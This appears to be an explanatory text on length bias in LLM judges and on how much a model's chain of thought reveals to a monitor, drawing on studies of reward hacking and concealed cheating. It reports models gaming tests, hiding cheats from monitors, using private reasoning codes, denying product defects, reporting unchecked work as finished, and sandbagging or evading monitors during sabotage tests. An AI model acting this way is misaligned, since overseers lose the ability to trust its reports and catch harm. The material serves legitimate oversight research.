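The answer is right, but this test would mark it wrong because it is long. A length-based detector would then appear to have found an error. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade their sentence-length answers because answers of that length overlap too little with a short reference.

*The Illusion of Progress* found the same pattern when an LLM judge labelled the answers, so word overlap cannot fully explain it. Length is still a fragile signal for a filter. "Canberra" and "Sydney" are both one-word answers, and a developer who trains a model to be brief may shorten its wrong answers without making them more accurate. A filter that flags long answers would also flag many careful ones.

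### Judges that prefer longer answers

LLM judges can miss a secret that a text only hints at, and they can also mistake length for quality. Developers use them to compare models because human graders are slow and expensive. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one from a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

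In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed a model's win rate by changing only its prompt. The model was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that also served as the baseline, so its win rate against itself was 50%. Asking it to be as concise as possible lowered the win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

People also tend to prefer longer answers, which is why AlpacaEval's developers did not originally correct for this preference. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, can learn to give higher scores to longer answers that are no more helpful. Training a model to score well with such a reward model may make it wordier rather than better.

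To correct the win rate, Dubois and colleagues used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. Their formula for the probability that the judge prefers the tested model is

P(win) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms are

- θ, the general quality of the model compared with the baseline
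- d, the difference in length between the two answers, and s, the standard deviation of that difference
- φ, the strength of the judge's response to length for this model
- γ, the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ, how much that difficulty affects this model compared with the baseline

The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. It equals 0.76 when d is one standard deviation and 0.96 when d is two, and it never exceeds 1.

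After fitting the formula to the judge's past decisions, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. This estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. Suppose length contributes 1 to the sum for a wordy answer and everything else contributes −0.4. The answer's original probability of winning is logistic(0.6), or 65%, and its corrected probability is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

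With the correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% when its answers were concise to 51.6% when they were detailed. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places in the ranking. Several open models with long answers dropped eight places.

The corrected ranking also agreed more closely with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

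A developer can still manipulate the corrected score, for example by cutting every answer to a few characters except those that are already good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the other answers' losses to their shortness. In a test of this method on GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% without length correction and 25.9% with it. Dubois and colleagues limited how much the formula can attribute to length, which reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the length a model was told to aim for still moved its corrected score between 23% and 29%.

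The correction also assumes that equal length is the fair comparison. If a patient asks for all the side effects of a drug, a complete list has to be longer than a partial one. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes an analysis which concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. The same researchers also adapted AlpacaEval to compare each answer with a reference of similar length, so they don't have to estimate what the judge would have preferred.

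### Length and current judges

Studies have found that judges of spoken answers prefer longer ones. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), LLM judges had a length bias of 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for human judges, so people shared much of the preference. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every model tested tended to choose the longer of two answers that people had rated as equally good. This hardly affected the ranking of the systems, because only about a fifth of the pairs were ties and the bias did not favour any particular system.

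Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about written answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, took 50 answers and had a model expand them to about 2.8 times their length without adding new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, instead used 2,391 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a collection of answers that human experts have compared. They calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. All five of Soumik's judges were among their 21:

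| Judge | Bias towards length on padded pairs (Soumik) | Correlation with length on ordinary pairs (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

None of the 21 judges, which included models released as late as March 2026, had a correlation above 0.011. Both results can be true because ordinary answers differ in accuracy and usefulness, which may outweigh length, while the answers in a padded pair differ in little besides length. A correlation near zero can also hide a bias. If the longer answers in a collection are slightly worse on average, a preference for length may cancel out the effect of their lower quality. Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions for the judges and warn that their result does not mean the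 problem is solved.

Soumik's sample is small. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12, for example, means it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than it chose the longer one. Another test suggests that the judges were not responding to length alone. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings, lists and bold type to plain prose with the same content, with bias scores from 0.40 to 0.76. In a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced this bias in some models, but none of the nine methods Soumik tried consistently reduced the bias towards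 length. An operator therefore has to test the judge it plans to use, for example on padded copies of its own model's replies.

A model used as a judge can be consistent and still biased, so repeating a judgement is not enough to test it. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pairs of answers again, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose each position about half the time. An operator who had this judge compare the same pair ten times and measured the entropy of its verdicts would get a score close to zero, just as with the model that always answers "Sydney". Swapping the order of the two answers would expose the bias.

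## How much a model's reasoning text tells a monitor

An operator can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting or answering, as well as its answers. A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that reads this reasoning to predict whether the output will have some property, such as containing a cheat. For example, a programming assistant might write code that passes the tests the assistant can see and fails on everything else. This can be hard to notice in the code, but the reasoning sometimes contains the plan. Because the reasoning comes first, the operator may also be able to stop a harmful action before the model takes it.

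The length of the reasoning sets only an upper limit on how much a monitor can learn from it. A more exact measure is the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Even this measure includes a lot of information that is useless to the monitor.

### Splitting the shared information

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, call the prompt X, the reasoning Z, the output O and the property of interest Y. They assume that Y depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt. The quantity I(O;Z|X) is what the reasoning tells about the output to someone who has already read the prompt. It has two parts:

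I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The first part is the information the reasoning gives about the property. The second is the information it gives about the rest of the output once the property is known. We can prove the formula by adding up the information the reasoning gives about the output and the property together, in two different orders. Taking the property first gives the right-hand side. Taking the output first gives the left-hand side, because the reasoning adds no information about the property once the prompt and output are known.

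Suppose that an assistant's programs differ in only two ways, each as random as a separate coin flip. One is whether the variables have long or short names, and the other is whether the program cheats. The prompt gives no hint of either, so a monitor that reads only the prompt is right about cheating half the time. What it gains from the reasoning depends on what the reasoning reveals:

| The reasoning reveals | Bits shared with the output | Bits about cheating | Monitor's accuracy |
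|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Only the naming style | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Only whether the program cheats | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 100% |

A monitor therefore cannot detect cheating from reasoning that carries no information about the output, but shared information alone is not enough. One shared bit can be all the monitor needs or no use to it, much as Smith's two programs leaked similar numbers of bits but did very different amounts of harm.

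Anwar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy above what the prompt alone allows:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × I(Y;Z|X))

The formula uses natural logarithms, so it measures information in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). If the reasoning contains 0.01 bits of information about cheating, the gain is at most √(2 × 0.00693), or about 12 percentage points. With a full bit, as in the coin-flip example, the limit is 118 points, which rules out nothing because a gain can't exceed 100. The limit is useful only when the reasoning contains very little information about the property.

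Fano's inequality gives the minimum information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. For a yes-or-no property that is equally likely either way, the monitor needs at least 0.119 bits of information about the property to be right 70% of the time, and at least 0.531 bits to be right 90% of the time. One clear sentence can supply that much, but thousands of tokens may not if they are about something else.

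### Two ways a real monitor falls short

An ideal monitor knows exactly which outputs tend to follow from a piece of reasoning, and recognises the property in any output. Anwar and colleagues attribute a real monitor's shortfall to two errors: the information gap, which is how badly it predicts the output from the reasoning, and the elicitation error, which is how badly it would judge the property even if it knew the output. Its accuracy is below the ideal monitor's by at most the square root of twice the sum of these errors, which are again measured in nats.

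A model would create a large information gap if its reasoning described a cheat whenever it worked honestly and sounded honest whenever it cheated. If it cheated half the time, the reasoning would carry one full bit of information about whether it cheated. An ideal monitor would always be right, but one that took the text at face value would always be wrong. Steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, can have a similar effect. Using a copy of the same model as the monitor removes the gap, because the copy would be able to decode the reasoning, but it might still misjudge what counts as cheating.

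*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) provides an example of elicitation error. It studied models that learned during training to rationalise breaking written rules. As training went on, a small monitor more often caught a violation from the answer alone but accepted it after reading the reasoning as well. A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases, but the researchers considered it too expensive to run on everything. A cascade would not necessarily help, because the small monitor might not pass a case on to the stronger one after accepting the rationalisation.

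Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which are not very good at reasoning in hidden codes.

Real monitors can do better when they read a model's reasoning as well as its output, because the reasoning may include a plain description of something that would take a lot of work to deduce from the code. In theory, a monitor that reads the output should never need the reasoning, because the prompt and output already determine the property being monitored as well as anything can.

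### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues tested whether training could keep the reasoning informative. They gave models with 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 family, three kinds of task, each with a loophole:

- In short programming problems, the model saw two tests but not a third, so code written only for the two visible tests earned the full reward.
- In difficult mathematics problems, any negative number earned the same reward as the right answer.
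- In translating theorems into Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check, any statement that compiled earned the reward, even a trivial one.

To make cheating more likely, the researchers first trained the programming model on some examples of cheating and gave the mathematics model hints. The monitor was another Qwen2.5 model, which read the prompt and the reasoning but not the answer. In some runs, the model earned an extra reward when the monitor found no sign of cheating.

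A further reward encouraged shared information. The software generates 16 attempts at each prompt, then scores each output by comparing its own reasoning with the whole group's:

score = log p(output | its own reasoning) − log (average of p(output | reasoning) over all 16)

If the model gives an output a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning that produced it, and 0.2 on average across the group, the score is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the output is equally likely whichever reasoning comes before it, the score is 0. Training doesn't require anyone to label outputs as cheating, and it divides the score by the output's length so that the model isn't rewarded for writing longer outputs.

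These were the results at the end of training:

| Task | Rewards | Outputs that cheat | Genuine successes | Monitor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Task only | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% |
| Programming | Task and monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% |
| Programming | Task, monitor and shared information | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% |
| Mathematics | Task only | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
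| Mathematics | Task, monitor and shared information | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% |
| Lean | Task only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Lean | Task, monitor and shared information | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% |

The mathematics and Lean models began to hide their cheating even when they gained nothing by fooling the monitor. For example, a mathematics model might write several correct steps and then give a negative number. Rewarding models for satisfying the monitor made the concealment worse on all three tasks. Cheating fell sharply with the reward for shared information. Genuine success rates were fairly close to those of models trained without the loophole on programming (78.3%) and mathematics (23.6%), but well below them on Lean (34.1%). A replication on Lean with a Gemma model gave similar results.

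The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because they count all of the monitor's verdicts. Only 1.3% of the mathematics answers involve cheating, so a monitor that called every answer honest would be right 98.7% of the time, above the 94.3% in the table. The 94.3% figure is therefore little evidence that the monitor can detect cheating.

The estimate of shared information also predicts a monitor's accuracy poorly. On the programming task, the estimate was close to zero both with and without the monitor reward (0.004 and 0.002 nats), but the monitor's accuracy was 28.5% in one case and 92.5% in the other.

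A model could raise its score by copying its answer into its reasoning, without reasoning more openly. On Lean, 53% of the reasoning texts contained the complete final answer, compared with none of those from a model trained without the loophole. When Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied passages, the monitor's accuracy barely changed, from 51.2% to 51.6%. They think the model was mostly using the reasoning to draft its answer.

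A more serious objection is that a model could write its reasoning in a private code that the monitor can't read. Anwar and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and rewarded it for answering correctly while making the monitor predict a wrong answer. The model learned to leave out steps. The monitor then rejected almost all of the model's reasoning, though about 60% of the answers were correct. When the model wrote out every step, nearly 100% were correct.

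Five more runs used the reward for shared information. In one, the model stopped fooling the monitor and showed its work. In three, it concealed less, but sometimes wrote mistakes into the reasoning and ignored them in the answer. In the fifth, it wrote reasoning that the monitor could not follow and got by far the highest score for shared information, although it failed at the equations. The score is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so it counts information that only the model can read.

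### Confessing to a cheat or giving it up

Even if no private code develops, shared information can rise because the model changes its behaviour. Suppose a model always cheats after writing a vague, innocent-sounding paragraph. Since it always cheats, its reasoning carries no information about whether it will. If it starts solving half the problems honestly, with detailed working, a reader can tell from the reasoning which outputs are cheats. The reasoning now carries one bit about cheating, even though the model still hasn't described any of its cheats.

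Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, call this "replacement", and use "revelation" for a model that keeps cheating but becomes open about it. They started with a programming model that cheated often and hid it well, then trained it to increase shared information, concentrating on the least informative reasoning. They did not reward it for solving the problems or satisfying a monitor. They also penalized it for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code.

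| Measure | Before | After, with the penalty | After, without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Genuine successes | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheats that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Other outputs that it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

Without the penalty, the model cheated least, but many of its programs were simply wrong, and the monitor raised far more false alarms.

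With the penalty, the number of undetected cheats per 1,000 programs fell from about 851 to 167. Even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of cheats, the number would have fallen to about 262, because the model cheated much less often.

To find out what had changed, Anwar and colleagues gave the new model's reasoning to the old model and had the old model write the code. The old model solved 47.6% of the problems this way, up from 12.0% with its own reasoning. The new model solved 48.2% from the same reasoning. The old model could therefore already turn honest reasoning into working code, and the training had mainly made such reasoning more common. This is a good result for the operator, but the higher score doesn't show that the model became more candid to the same degree.

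Another experiment provides better evidence that training can make a model's reasoning more revealing. A customer service model had learned to deny known product defects and to hide its reasons from a monitor. Training on shared information reduced these denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of replies about defective products, and raised the share of denials that the monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%. That share might have risen only because the denials that were hardest to detect had disappeared, so the researchers looked only at situations where the model made denials both before and after training. In those situations, the share caught rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, so the reasoning behind the remaining denials had become more revealing.

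### Does longer reasoning reveal more?

Token counts would be a simple way to estimate how much a monitor can learn if longer reasoning were reliably more revealing. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) cites Guan and colleagues (2025), who reported that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, and Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), who reported that it is harder for models to control. The paper therefore uses high reasoning effort for all seven models it tests.

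For a more direct test, Anwar and colleagues deliberately shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by training it to answer with fewer tokens. An LLM judge then rated whether the reasoning included every step needed to reach the answer and whether a person could follow it, for a combined score from 0 to 4.

| Questions | Median tokens of reasoning, before and after | Monitorability score, before and after |
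|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 881 → 261 | 3.79 → 3.48 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 2,646 → 1,255 | 3.87 → 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 258 → 89 | 3.96 → 3.87 |

The scores fell slightly on all three sets. On the science questions, cutting 70% of the tokens lowered the score by about 8%. The type of task affected the score more than length did. The shortened MMLU-Pro reasoning, with a median of 89 tokens, scored higher than the original science reasoning, with 881. An operator can therefore compare lengths only within one kind of task. The judge may also have favoured longer texts, as LLM judges sometimes do.

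Shorter reasoning was also easier for the model to control. Anwar and colleagues gave the model instructions that restricted how it could write its reasoning, because the ability to follow them could help a model hide its plans. The original model complied 3.2% of the time and wrote a median of 681 tokens. The version with shortened reasoning complied 9.1% of the time and wrote a median of 230. Part of the difference arises because a model has fewer chances to break a rule in a short text. Adjusted for length, the second version's compliance rate was 6.1%, still nearly twice the original model's.

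A longer text may also be mostly padding. To find the consequential passages, Anwar and colleagues stopped a model's reasoning at various points, had the model finish it many times from each point, and recorded how often it reached the original answer. They counted a passage as consequential if adding it clearly changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one experiment on ethical judgments, training on shared information increased the average length of the reasoning from 33 sentences to 61, nearly doubling what a monitor would have to read. The share of texts with at least one consequential passage rose from 15% to 18%, which is within the margin of error, but the share of passages that were consequential fell from 7.3% to 4.3%.

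Outside monitors may not see a model's full reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* had access only to Anthropic's summaries of the reasoning for the three Claude models it tested. A summary made from the reasoning alone cannot contain more information about the output than the reasoning does, although it may be easier to read. Hiding the reasoning makes a model harder to copy, but it also gives outsiders less to monitor.

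### Less revealing reasoning in newer models

A model's answer can also depart from a clear plan in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues collected such cases from developers' own reports. In one test, OpenAI gave models coding tasks but not the tools needed to complete them. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mentioned the problem and often the option of telling the user, but its final reply could still present unchecked work as finished. The older GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would proceed as if the changes had been made, which gave a monitor some warning.

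When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a further decline in how much a model's reasoning text tells a monitor. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests undetected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

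OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The equation experiment fits this view, since its small model lost accuracy when it left out steps. But a more capable model can do more without writing anything down, so the range of such tasks may grow.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do rather than how often it does it. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a note added six days after the release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring.

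Longer reasoning does not make up for the decline in Astra's monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator who had used the older model to work out how many reasoning tokens a monitor needs would therefore have to repeat the tests on Astra.
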